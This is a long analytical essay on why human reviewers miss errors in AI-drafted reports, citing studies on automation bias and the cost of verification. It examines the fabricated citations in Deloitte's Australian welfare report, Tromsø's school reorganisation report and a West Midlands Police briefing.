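Even people whose job is to find errors can be swayed by how an answer is presented. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged answers from several models over three rounds. They often confused criteria they were meant to judge separately, such as whether an answer was correct, relevant or supported. As the tasks became denser, they relied more on surface features and let well-formed wrong answers pass. The researchers also changed the rating forms between rounds, so the shift can't be attributed to density alone.

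Explanations can make a reviewer more likely to miss errors. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed experiments on how people respond to AI answers that may be false. They found that explanations on their own can make people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, whereas cited sources tend to reduce reliance on incorrect ones. They suggest that an explanation makes an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate, while a source makes it easier to check. Sources only help if somebody opens them, and a report with 45 footnotes can look well supported to a reviewer who opens none.

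### Recognising AI text and distrusting it

A senior reviewer who doesn't know which paragraphs a model wrote is unlikely to recognise them reliably enough to check them first. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 392 members of the US public judged whether a person or a chatbot had written replies to patients. They were right about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In another study in the review, patients couldn't tell the difference for 76% of messages.

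*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found that 1,054 people could not reliably distinguish machine-written news from human-written news. However, about 98% of the items were machine-written, which left few human-written ones for comparison, and some came from old models such as GPT-3.5. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, because it reports 2,318 judgments, or about two per person, but says that each participant judged at least five items. Its conclusion agrees with the earlier research it cites, but these problems mean it adds less evidence than the number of participants suggests.

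Recognising that AI wrote a passage wouldn't reveal its errors. Loth and colleagues had checked their AI-written items for factual consistency, so a participant could spot the machine's style in an accurate item. The greater danger is that a reviewer may think a paragraph sounds like a colleague's writing and check it less carefully.

People often rate a text lower if they believe that AI wrote it. Hazra and colleagues cite experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators preferred academic text labelled as human to identical text labelled as AI, even when the labels were wrong. The effect is milder among patients and volunteers. Hu and colleagues describe a survey of 1,455 people who preferred AI-drafted replies to doctors' own, but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was involved. In another study, volunteers found replies more empathetic when they were labelled as human.

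This looks like the opposite of automation bias, but disliking AI text doesn't seem to make people check it. The evidence so far suggests that labelling a draft as AI-assisted would do little to make reviewers more careful. In the trial by Hazra and colleagues, telling participants that an abstract came from AI had only a minor effect on how much they edited it. The amount of editing evened out mainly because participants edited human abstracts less once they knew that a person had written them. Blanchard and colleagues report that a general warning about ChatGPT's mistakes did not change how medical students took its diagnostic advice. Another study they reviewed made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of particular false statements.

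### Whether people open the sources

Most experiments record whether people accepted a wrong answer, but few record whether they tried to verify it. Blanchard and colleagues consider this a major gap, because someone can suspect an answer is wrong and use it anyway, or check it and still miss the error.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to use an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Each person received three answers of about 200 words, two of which broke a requirement in the instructions. For example, an answer might give a two-week delivery time for a lock that had to be installed within one week. Every paragraph of advice had a button that opened its source. For half of the participants, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences.

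| | No questions first | Questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers for which people opened a source | 46% | 37% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Faulty answers in which people named the error | 38% | 30% |

The difference in acceptance is statistically significant, but the other two differences could be due to chance. In both groups, people usually opened no source and failed to name the error. Yet 143 of the 180 said they always or often compare options and check details themselves when working with AI. Staff will probably say that they verify AI output if their employer asks.

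Participants could find these errors without the sources, because the requirements stayed on the screen beside the answer. In a pilot with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues had also tested factual errors, where the answer contradicted its source. Six people found the broken requirement and only one found the factual error, so the researchers left factual errors out of the main experiment. That result may be the study's most relevant one for official reports, since a misattributed citation is this kind of error. But the sample was tiny and consisted of paid online volunteers, and a professional reviewer should do better.

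Errors were also common here, appearing in two of three answers, yet people missed most of them. This suggests that a low error rate isn't the only reason people miss errors. It doesn't refute the prevalence effect, though, because three answers gave participants little chance to learn how often the assistant was wrong.

Afterwards, the researchers explained each error and asked whether the participant had noticed it. People who remembered noticing the specific problem had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. People who had only suspected that something was wrong had accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). Some may have claimed a suspicion in hindsight, but if these answers are roughly right, a vague doubt barely changed what people did. A reviewer who thinks a figure looks odd needs to ask a question somebody can answer, such as which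 table it came from.

### Finding what one expects

Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. It is a particular risk for an author who has told a model what to argue, because the draft presents the author's own view in good prose. For instance, the false statement about solar prices in the Hawaiʻi electricity report supported its author's argument.

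In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, participants who had answered the assistant's questions felt that it understood them better. They also spent an average of 55 seconds on its answers before evaluating them, compared with 81 seconds for other participants. The assistant had asked about two of the three parts of each decision. When the error was in one of those two parts, participants accepted 60% of the answers unchanged, compared with 43% when it was in the third. They also named the error less often, in 23% of cases compared with 37%.

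The faulty paragraphs still followed participants' stated preferences. Someone who had asked to install the lock themselves got advice on doing so, but with a delivery date that was too late. Seeing their preference in the paragraph apparently reassured people about the rest of it. A consultant who gives a model detailed instructions and sees it follow them could easily make the same mistake.

Researching a claim online doesn't always correct a false impression. In one experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people long answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 and let them investigate the claims online. Although the participants knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", they became more confident in its answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. This is probably because people search for the terms an answer uses and stop when they find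 a page that seems to agree.

This is a reason to check a claim against the source the draft cites, and not just search the web for support. A web search will usually turn up something that sounds similar. Because the cited source is fixed in advance, a reviewer can't unconsciously pick a more supportive one, although they can still read it too generously. Recchia's participants also faced questions outside their expertise. A department's officials would be harder to mislead about their own programme.

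### From cockpits and clinics to reports

In Skitka's simulation, a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, and a student who was looking elsewhere lost the chance to respond. A draft stays the same while someone reviews it, so momentary inattention should matter less for reports, and never opening the source should matter more. Skitka's participants were undergraduates, not pilots, though she notes that a parallel study found automation bias in professional crews too.

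Skitka's students had the correct information on the same screen as the wrong advice. The doctors had less information, but they could have caught most of the planted errors using their medical training and the patient's message. A senior colleague reviewing a consultancy report often has neither the sources nor the specialist knowledge, and so may catch a fabricated quotation less often than the doctors caught errors. An author with a week and the original documents may do better than the doctors. The doctors' catch rate of a quarter to a third should therefore not be used as the rate for reports or court filings.

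Doctors also behave differently at work. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals in New York and found they used only 19.4% of the AI drafts available to them. Hu and colleagues describe another live pilot in which staff used just 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. These figures make clinicians at work look much more selective than Biro's doctors, 35% to 45% of whom sent faulty drafts untouched. But clinicians reject drafts for their tone or irrelevance as well as for errors, so a low rate of use doesn't show that they catch the errors in the drafts they keep.

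The New York system also produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. The extra drafts gave clinicians more to review, but nobody had to use them. A consultant has usually asked for the draft, has a deadline, and would have to write the chapter from scratch without it. The consultant's situation is therefore closer to that of the doctors in the simulation, who had to deal with every draft.

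In a large field experiment at Boston Consulting Group, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants some tasks that AI could handle and others that it could not. They measured the quality of the work and how much the consultants relied on the AI. Blanchard and colleagues classify it in their review as a study that did not examine whether the consultants verified the AI's output. To measure how often reviewers catch errors in reports, researchers would have to plant fabricated quotations and misattributed citations in a full-length draft, give professional reviewers the sources and a normal deadline, and log which sources they opened.

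## What checking costs and how much of it is enough

Organisations use AI for drafting mainly to save time, and verifying the whole draft uses up some of the time saved. A reviewer may therefore skip a check because they or their employer decided the hours were more useful elsewhere, not because their attention lapsed.

### Whether verification cancels the time saved

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that AI often has negligible net value for lawyers. Net value is the time and money AI saves, minus the cost of verifying its output by hand. Lawyers must not mislead a court, so they have to verify everything, and Yuvaraj expects the need for verification to grow with any gain in efficiency. In a commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he writes that the more lawyers trust AI, the more its mistakes cost their clients. He calls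 the argument a hypothesis.

Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* illustrates how long checking can take with a hypothetical research task that would normally take ten hours. If a model's answer cites 25 cases, checking that each one exists and supports the point could take eight hours or more, which is at least 19 minutes per case.

Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) replies that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, so AI creates no new duty. It argues that editing a decent draft is faster than writing from nothing, even with verification, and objects that Yuvaraj has no time-and-motion data. The article has little data either, only a passing reference to one study. A reader's comment below it raises a better objection, that a lawyer can look up a real case quickly but may spend a long time searching for an invented one. However, a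 reviewer doesn't have to prove that a case is invented and can ask the drafter for a copy after a short search fails.

Some measurements from outside legal research support Slaw's position. For *GDPval*, a test of AI on professional work, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025) asked experts how long its tasks take, and their answers averaged 404 minutes. Reviewing a finished piece of work took 109 minutes, or 27% as long, according to monitoring software. But the reviewers were ranking the work by quality, which may take less time than opening every source.

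Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses these figures to estimate the time saved with GPT-5, a 2025 model that needed about 4.5 minutes per draft. If an expert reviewed every draft and could fix the bad ones instantly, each task would take 290 minutes less than it would unaided. If the expert had to redo every draft that graders hadn't rated better than a human's, the saving would fall to 44 minutes. The expert spends 109 minutes reviewing each draft in both cases, so the entire drop comes from redoing the work.

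Nazzal, Morris and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Write a Review Article*, recorded the hours spent on three articles about how nerves affect fracture healing. The team wrote one by hand in 168 hours. Another, for which ChatGPT running GPT-4 wrote the draft and chose the references, took 118 hours, including 27 hours of fact-checking. Using ChatGPT therefore saved 50 hours, but it would have saved 77 without the fact-checking, which used up about a third of the potential saving. The team removed 43 of the draft's 55 references because six didn't exist and 37 didn't match the sentence they were cited for. Fact-checking took about half an hour per reference, although that time also covered the text.

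For the third article, the team gave ChatGPT the papers they had already found for the handwritten one. Fact-checking the 176 citations took only 7.4 hours, or two and a half minutes each. But finding and reading those papers had taken 43 hours, and the article as a whole took only three hours less than writing by hand. Verification seems to take less time for people who already know the sources than for people who used AI to avoid reading them.

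Using AI can also make an article take longer to write. In the same project, Awosanya, Harris and colleagues (2024) spent 219 hours on an AI-assisted article about COVID-19 and 115 hours on one written without AI (*The Utility of AI in Writing a Scientific Review Article*). Fact-checking accounted for only 11 of the 104 extra hours. Editing accounted for 74, rising from 54 hours to 128.

These are only a few articles, written with an old model, but they suggest that verification usually cancels only part of the saving. Yuvaraj's argument is most plausible for legal research, where finding and reading the cases is most of the job. It is a poor excuse for filing an invented case, because searching for a case by title takes far less time than reading a judgment.

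Checking is harder when reviewers can't get the sources. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes software that processes a typical paper, with about 39 references, in 11 minutes. In a test on 992 references, the software could get the full text of only 57.6%, and 231 had no free copy anywhere online. A reviewer without the right subscriptions would have the same difficulty.

### Who pays for a skipped check

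The person who skips a check saves time immediately, while an error may harm someone else much later. Lijo quantifies this trade-off using the experiment at Boston Consulting Group. On a task chosen because the model would handle it badly, consultants working without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes per task but gave about 25 more wrong answers per 100 tasks. Lijo calculates that the AI was worth using only if someone could later undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. Correcting a published report takes much longer, and Deloitte also had to refund part of its fee to the Australian government.

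Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) note in *Who Checks the Citations?* that in litigation the work of checking passes to opposing lawyers, clerks and judges. They gave 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models and found that newer models put more citations in each document. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, while later models cited less familiar ones, which are harder to verify. Lawyers could therefore have more checking to do even if models invented a smaller share of their citations.

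*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) makes a similar argument about research papers, where every reader who wants to verify a claim has to repeat the work of checking it. It would take less work overall for the author to check once, but the author would do all of that work and get only some of the benefit.

In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 researchers who review conference papers, and 178 named a lack of time as an obstacle to checking citations. One reviewer told them in an interview, "I don't have time to review every reference paper". The average paper at CHI, one of the conferences in the survey, had about 15 references in the 1980s and more than 80 in 2024.

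Lack of time is only one reason reviewers don't check citations. Some of the reviewers Fang and colleagues interviewed considered checking the literature the author's job, and only one of the six sets of conference guidelines in the study told reviewers to look up citations. But authors may not be checking either. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 39 of 94 authors said they paste in references without checking them, and 77% of 30 reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly.

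Lawyers have given courts similar explanations. In 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, an Indiana lawyer who cited a fake case said a three-day deadline and a busy schedule had left no time to review a paralegal's draft carefully. Checking that the brief's cases existed would probably have taken an hour or two, though three days may well be too short to write a good brief. Lawyers facing a penalty also have a reason to blame their workload.

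In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases and found that 90% of the firms involved were solo practices or had 25 lawyers or fewer. She links this to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff. That may be right, but small practices make up much of the profession, so the figure doesn't show that their lawyers are more likely to file false material.

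An employer can make time for checking. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials at a university, recommends that verification count towards tutors' workloads and that course teams log the time it takes. Otherwise, it warns, the efficiency gain turns into unpaid work for staff on insecure contracts. A consultancy could likewise budget hours for verification in each project. If it cuts the budget by all the time AI is supposed to save, it leaves no paid time for checking.

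### How long a reviewer should spend

The American Bar Association tells lawyers to decide how much to verify AI output based on the tool and the task. But lawyers can't work out the right amount without knowing the failure rates, and Williams points out that nobody has measured them.

Lijo's model shows how the calculation would work with that information. Suppose an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten to fix, but wastes 600 minutes if it gets out. If the draft contains an error, each minute of checking has about a one-in-five chance of finding it, which would save 590 minutes. Another minute is therefore worthwhile as long as the chance that an error remains is above 5/590, or about 0.85%. The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on a draft from a tool that makes an error in 10% of its drafts, and less than one minute if the rate is 1%.

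In both cases the reviewer stops at the same point, so about 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. In this model, a better tool saves time but doesn't make the published work more accurate until its own error rate falls below 0.85%.

A reviewer who overestimates the 10% tool, thinking it makes errors in only 1% of drafts, saves about 12 minutes on each draft but lets through ten times as many errors. After counting the time needed to deal with those errors, the misjudgment adds 33.5 minutes per draft. Lijo found the same pattern when Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed drafts containing nine figures each. When Lijo told the model that 3% of the drafts had an error and the true share was 30%, it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of them, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The model's instructions stated the costs, and people may not weigh them as precisely.

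### Checking a random sample

A reviewer who can't verify every reference can still verify some at random, because a reference list is a fixed set of items to draw from. Williams argues that sampling statistics don't apply to a generated document, because it is a single piece of writing and not a sample from a larger set. That is a fair objection to judging a whole argument from a few paragraphs, but it doesn't rule out sampling references.

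If a list has N references, of which m are false, and the reviewer checks k of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false reference is

1 − C(N−m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The bottom of the fraction counts every sample the reviewer could draw, and the top counts the samples that contain only sound references. The fraction is therefore the chance of missing all the false ones.

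South Africa's draft AI policy, which the government later withdrew, had 67 sources. According to the news site iAfrica, a civil rights group found that at least six of them were AI hallucinations. With six false references, checking ten sources at random would find at least one about 64% of the time, and checking 20 would do so about 89% of the time. The true chances may be higher, since six is a minimum.

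KPMG's customer service report had 45 citations, and GPTZero judged 40 of them faulty. A reviewer who checked one citation at random would have an 89% chance of finding a faulty one. Checking two would raise that to about 99%, because the chance that both were among the other five is 5/45 × 4/44, or about 1%.

The table also includes a hypothetical list with one false reference and a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in which researchers found 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492.

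| Reference list | 1 check | 2 checks | 10 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG: 40 faulty of 45 | 89% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| South Africa: 6 false of 67 | 9% | 17% | 64% | 89% |
| ENISA: 26 incorrect of 492 | 5% | 10% | 42% | 67% |
| Imaginary list: 1 false of 67 | 1% | 3% | 15% | 30% |

Almost any checking would have revealed the problem at KPMG. Of the 45 citations, 40 were faulty. Because 28 of those had a real source, a lenient reviewer might have corrected a garbled title and looked no further. But 26 of the 45 were either too vague to trace or had a source that didn't support the claim at all. Checking three citations at random would have had a 93% chance of finding at least one of these 26, and would have taken an hour and a half at half an hour each.

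Judging by the numbers, probably nobody at KPMG compared even three random citations with their sources and acted on the result. Somebody may have corrected a few entries and stopped there, which would fit GPTZero's suspicion that a person had edited nine of them. By contrast, a reviewer of South Africa's policy could have checked ten sources in good faith and still had more than a one-in-three chance of finding nothing wrong.

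The formula assumes that the reviewer chooses citations at random. The peer reviewers whom Fang and colleagues interviewed instead chose the citations that mattered most to a paper's argument and skipped the background ones. This is a sensible way to protect the main findings, but it can miss invented citations elsewhere. A reviewer who checked only the nine differently formatted entries in KPMG's list would have seen four of its five accurate citations. A better method is to check every citation behind a main finding and then choose from the rest with a random number generator.

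The formula also assumes that reviewers recognise every false reference they check. Searching for titles won't reveal a misattributed citation, for example. If reviewers recognised only half of the false references they checked, they would find at least one in 20 checks of South Africa's list about 63% of the time, instead of 89%.

### Why a clean sample proves little

One fabricated reference shows that something went wrong in the drafting and is a good reason to verify the whole list. Finding none in a sample is much weaker evidence that the list is sound. If a reviewer checks 20 of 67 references, a list with seven false ones would still pass about 7% of the time. To have a 95% chance of catching a single false reference, the reviewer would have to check 64 of the 67, so they might as well check them all, especially in a court filing, where one invented case can bring a penalty.

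A run of error-free documents doesn't justify trusting the next one either, unless the run is very long. Under the rule Lijo uses, a reviewer must fully check about 300 drafts and find no errors to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one draft in 100 contains an error. The drafts must also come from the same tool doing the same kind of task. Williams notes that a model's performance can shift even when its name stays the same, so the tool may have changed before the reviewer reaches the 300th draft.

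## Why several rounds of review miss the same error

An organisation that can't verify everything in a draft may ask several people to read it instead. The author, a senior colleague, the client and a publisher might all read the same report and still miss a citation to an invented book, because each may be relying on the others to check the sources and none may have opened them.

### How much an extra reviewer adds

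Suppose, purely for illustration, that each reviewer misses 70% of the errors in a draft. The chance that three reviewers all miss a particular error is

P(first misses it) × P(second misses it, given that the first did) × P(third misses it, given that the first two did)

If three reviewers work independently and each misses 70% of the errors in a document, together they miss 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343). If the second and third rely entirely on the first, they catch nothing the first missed, and the total stays at 70%. If they rely on earlier reviewers only partly, and each misses 90% of the errors that everyone before them missed, the total is 57% (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.567).

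Reviewers can miss the same errors even when they don't rely on each other's work. Suppose half of a draft's errors are visible on the page, such as contradictions between chapters, and each reviewer misses 40% of those. The other half are false quotations and misattributed citations, which a reviewer can find only by opening the sources, and nobody does. One reviewer misses 70% of all the errors. Three reviewers working independently still miss 53% between them, because they catch nearly all of the visible errors but none of the others. About 94% of the errors that reach print are then ones that a reviewer could have found only by checking the sources.

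Extra reviewers can also make each other less careful. Suppose one reviewer working alone misses 70% of errors, but each of three reviewers misses 90% because they know the others are checking too. If they miss errors independently, all three will miss 73% of them, slightly more than the one reviewer working alone.

### Flight crews and nurses

In two aviation studies, adding a second person did not reduce errors in using automated aids. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared two-person crews of students with students working alone in a flight simulation. The crews were as likely as the students working alone to miss events that the automated aid failed to announce, and to follow its instructions when other information contradicted them. *Aircrews and Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 2001) found that a second crew member did not protect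 professional pilots from such errors either.

A wrong instruction reaches both members of a crew at the same moment, so it can mislead them together. A colleague who reads a report alone a week later should be less influenced by the first reader's reaction, but usually knows that the first reader approved the draft.

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them, much as a second reviewer checks a report. In *Effectiveness of Double Checking to Reduce Medication Administration Errors* (2020), Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies of this practice and found too little evidence to say that two checks led to fewer errors than one.

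*Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) suggests that a second reviewer may miss an error because the first has influenced their check. The researchers observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital, which required a double check for 3,563 of them. The nurses nearly always did one, but only 36 of the checks were independent. In 3,296 cases the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, for example by stating the dose before the second nurse had worked it out. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors, but the study had too few independent checks to show how well those work.

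Reviewers of reports are probably in a worse position than the nurses, who had the prescription and the medicine in front of them. A partner who receives a chapter with a note that the references are finished has been told the answer, much as the nurses were, but often doesn't have the sources to check it.

### Deloitte's report on Australian welfare

Two Australian government departments have released letters and emails about the report that Deloitte had to correct in 2025. Readers can use these documents to trace the report's errors through several rounds of review.

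In December 2024 the employment department hired Deloitte to review the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system that automates penalties for welfare recipients. Part of the job was to compare the system's computer code with the law. Deloitte proposed using AI for this, and the department approved a tool based on ChatGPT that ran on the department's cloud account.

Deloitte explained in a letter of September 2, 2025, released by the Department of Finance, that it had used AI again at the end of the project. Before issuing the report, staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house AI system, for what the firm called "publishing related tasks". They had the tools shorten a summary of Deanna Amato's court case against the government. They also gave the tools a list of sources and draft citations to complete and format according to a style guide.

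A model asked to format citations may also fill in a missing year, title or page number, and may make it up. A senior colleague who has already approved the chapter has little reason to reread it for formatting changes, which sound harmless.

Deloitte told the finance department that its staff were trained to compare AI output with source materials, and that a review of the output "corrected some errors" but not all of them. That doesn't establish that anyone opened a source, because the corrections could have been to punctuation. The report cited a nonexistent book, attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, in six footnotes. A search for its title should have raised doubts about all six.

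The client also looked at the footnotes. On July 1, 2025, three days before the date on the final report, an official sent Deloitte a list of formatting problems, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released. The official had found broken links in 11 footnotes, some caused by a stray space in the address. The invented works had no links, so clicking every link would not have revealed them. Anyone who saw the list could reasonably have believed somebody had checked the references.

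The department had also hired Deloitte to provide assurance, and wrote afterwards that it had expected "the highest level of quality assurance". A client that buys a report on those terms is unlikely to think it should look up the cited books itself.

Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found the errors after publication. He said he knew "instantaneously" that Crawford's supposed book was either invented or a remarkably well-kept secret (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). He knew her work, and the title was outside her field. He also had no reason to rely on Deloitte's checks or the department's.

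### The reviews after publication

On August 22, 2025, a journalist at the Australian Financial Review asked about four of the report's sources. In its reply to the department that evening, Deloitte said the errors were limited to the footnotes and reference list, and attached a real source to replace each false one.

Some of the replacements are hard to explain as corrected formatting. Deloitte replaced the invented book by Crawford with a chapter she had written with two colleagues, and cited that chapter in all six footnotes without a page number. It replaced an invented article by Carolyn Adams on choice and responsibility in social security with a real one she had written on the structure of Australia's information commissioner's office. The journals and years are also different. It looks as if somebody searched for real publications by the same authors after the journalist asked, though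 Deloitte may have had drafts that show otherwise.

The fourth source did exist, but the report gave it the wrong title. Deloitte had cited an article by Terry Carney, a welfare law scholar, to support a recommendation for a more modular computer system. The journalist pointed out that Carney argued against "excessive restricted conditionality", meaning too many rigid conditions on welfare, and so opposed the kind of system Deloitte was citing him to justify. Deloitte called this conflict "largely academic" and "misguided", because modular software could make the system more flexible. Deloitte may be right about the software, but by its own account Carney didn't make that argument, so the citation still didn't support the recommendation.

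Five days later the journalist asked about the court case. The report attributed a quotation to "Justice Davis" at paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order in the Amato case. The judge's name was Davies, and the order contained neither the quotation nor paragraphs with those numbers. In three places, the report gave a case reference that belonged to an unrelated migration case.

Deloitte was therefore wrong to say that the errors were only in the footnotes and reference list. It had told the department that it reviewed the report "in light of the concerns raised", and the journalist's first concerns were about academic sources. The reviewers had good reason to be careful, but they seem to have checked mainly the parts of the report that the journalist had questioned.

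The department then checked the references itself and marked more than 40 entries for the final report as needing review. Many of the problems were minor, such as an outdated web page, but officials also could not find several papers that nobody had yet asked about. This check was much closer to verification than the July one, but it was still inconsistent. For some footnotes, officials noted that an ombudsman's report was number 2 of 2017, not number 3, but they accepted number 3 in others. They also accepted a Carney article in both the final report and a companion statement, although the two documents named different journals.

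Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a further review before the firm sent a corrected version of the report on September 26. That version still needed corrections, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced it on February 3, 2026, according to the report's web page, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The page doesn't list the corrections, so they may have been trivial.

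Deloitte has given two descriptions of its original review. In September it told the finance department that staff had reviewed the AI output and missed some errors. In an apology on October 14, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Both could be true if somebody looked over the citations but the firm did not carry out its required review. Deloitte did not say in either letter who checked the citations or whether that person opened any sources.

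### What Deloitte disclosed and repaid

The AI disclosure in the corrected report does not help explain the false citations, because it describes a different tool. In its letter of September 26, released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, Deloitte wrote that it had updated the methodology to record the agreed use of a tool that the department licensed and hosted. That tool was for analysing code. Deloitte did not mention in the letter that it had disclosed the AI it used on the citations and the case summary.

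*Deloitte to pay money back to Albanese government after using AI* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the report's update note, which lists corrections to the citations and the Amato summary but does not mention AI. Because the approved tool and MyAssist both used OpenAI's technology on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, a reader who saw both the note and the methodology could easily conclude that the approved tool had produced the errors.

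The department lacked this information too. Its deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, complained in September that Deloitte had never told it that generative AI caused the errors, although Deloitte had told the finance department that it had explained their cause. She also wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI. If the department had known in July that a chatbot had completed the citations, its official might have searched for the books as well as clicking the links.

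Rishniw asked for the final instalment of the fee, A$97,587.11 including tax, and Deloitte paid it. The Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) reports that finance officials confirmed at a Senate hearing on October 8 that the refund was A$97,587. The Greens wanted a full refund, so they had no reason to exaggerate the amount. The refund was about 22% of the A$440,000 contract.

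The whole report cost A$440,000 (roughly US$290,000), of which Deloitte repaid about US$64,000 at the same exchange rate. Accounts that give the refund as US$290,000 have confused it with the full price.

### Tromsø's unanswered comment

Deloitte did not say whose job it was to check the citations. In Tromsø, a municipality in northern Norway, no single person had final responsibility for quality assurance. The municipality published a proposal in February 2025 to reorganise its schools and kindergartens, with a background report that cited research on school size. It halted the public consultation after people outside the project found that some of the cited research did not exist.

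The municipality commissioned PwC's *Evaluering av bruk av kunstig intelligens i Tromsø kommune* (2025) to find out what had happened. According to PwC, staff gave ChatGPT a text they had already prepared about school sizes, had it write a summary, and then asked it for sources. PwC lists seven invented references. Because staff asked for sources after the text was written, even real ones would have shown only that somebody could find support for it.

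Three people led the work and did most of the writing. Each was responsible for checking their own text, and they rarely read each other's. Members of a larger project group read as much as they saw fit. Someone left a comment in the working document asking whether AI had generated the sources, but nobody followed this up adequately. PwC attributes this partly to nobody in the working group being responsible for such checks.

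The group told PwC that it had started checking the reference list but hadn't finished. It already had too much to do, and its deadline had moved forward by two days. Several senior managers received the documents on a Friday, and the project team presented the documents to the heads of schools and other units the following Monday. PwC judged the managers' review too general to find errors of this kind. A weekend is too short to verify a long report, but the errors still got through even though one section head had received a draft two weeks earlier because of holidays.

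Tromsø had several safeguards on paper. Its AI policy barred staff from relying on AI text being correct, but it may have taken effect only after they had used ChatGPT for the report. The education department had a six-stage procedure that included a manager's review, but some of the report's authors had never heard of it. The project's risk assessment covered 21 risks, including a shortage of time, but not AI. A separate document recorded all the planned countermeasures as implemented, but PwC doubted that they had been.

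University staff discovered the invented references in March, while preparing the teacher training programme's response to the consultation. They had taken no part in the drafting and looked up the references for their own purposes, so their check was independent, as was Rudge's reading of the Deloitte report.

PwC concluded that the false references had not affected the proposal, because the council had already decided in 2021 that it wanted fewer, larger schools. That conclusion is plausible, and the 2021 decision may also help explain why the managers missed the false references. Someone checking whether the proposal followed that decision could skip the research chapter.

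PwC relied on interviews and documents that it did not independently verify, so its account of how staff used ChatGPT may be incomplete. The local newspaper iTromsø (2026) later obtained hundreds of pages of chat logs and says they show poor control over the use of ChatGPT. The newspaper's own AI detector had also suggested that central parts of the report were generic AI text, but that is weaker evidence than the logs.

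### West Midlands Police and the match that never happened

West Midlands Police had a dedicated structure for validating intelligence, but some of the material in a briefing about a football match never went through it. The match was between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, in Birmingham on November 6, 2025. On October 16 the city council's safety advisory group, which takes advice from the police and other organisations, had decided that Maccabi's fans should not attend. After public criticism, the group's chair asked the police to put their evidence in writing for a new discussion on October 24.

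The police report referred to a November 2023 match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that never took place. In *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary, Cooke (2026) writes that an interviewee attributed the reference to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Cooke also found that the commander responsible for intelligence had not been involved in preparing the police report.

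The match is one of eight inaccuracies that Cooke lists, and some of the others may have had nothing to do with AI. The report stated that the Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in 2024. Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had deployed 1,200 and had mentioned 5,000 only in connection with a match in Paris. The West Midlands force's records gave a third figure, about 2,000. However, the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, cites confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from Copilot.

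Repetition made the false claims look better supported. Some appeared in a letter from a senior commander on October 10. The report of October 24 repeated them, with approval from the most senior level of the force, and an officer told inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on that report. Senior officers later repeated some of the claims to MPs. A reader who compared these documents and statements would have found them consistent, because they drew on the same unverified material.

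The advisory group had noticed that the evidence was thin. On October 9 its chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale", and later for information robust enough for the group to rely on. The force responded with more detail, some of it false. The committee criticised the group for not challenging the police, since the events in Amsterdam were on the public record, but accepted that members would not have wanted to second-guess a partner organisation. Members were there partly to hear specialist advice, and the police were the specialists on disorder.

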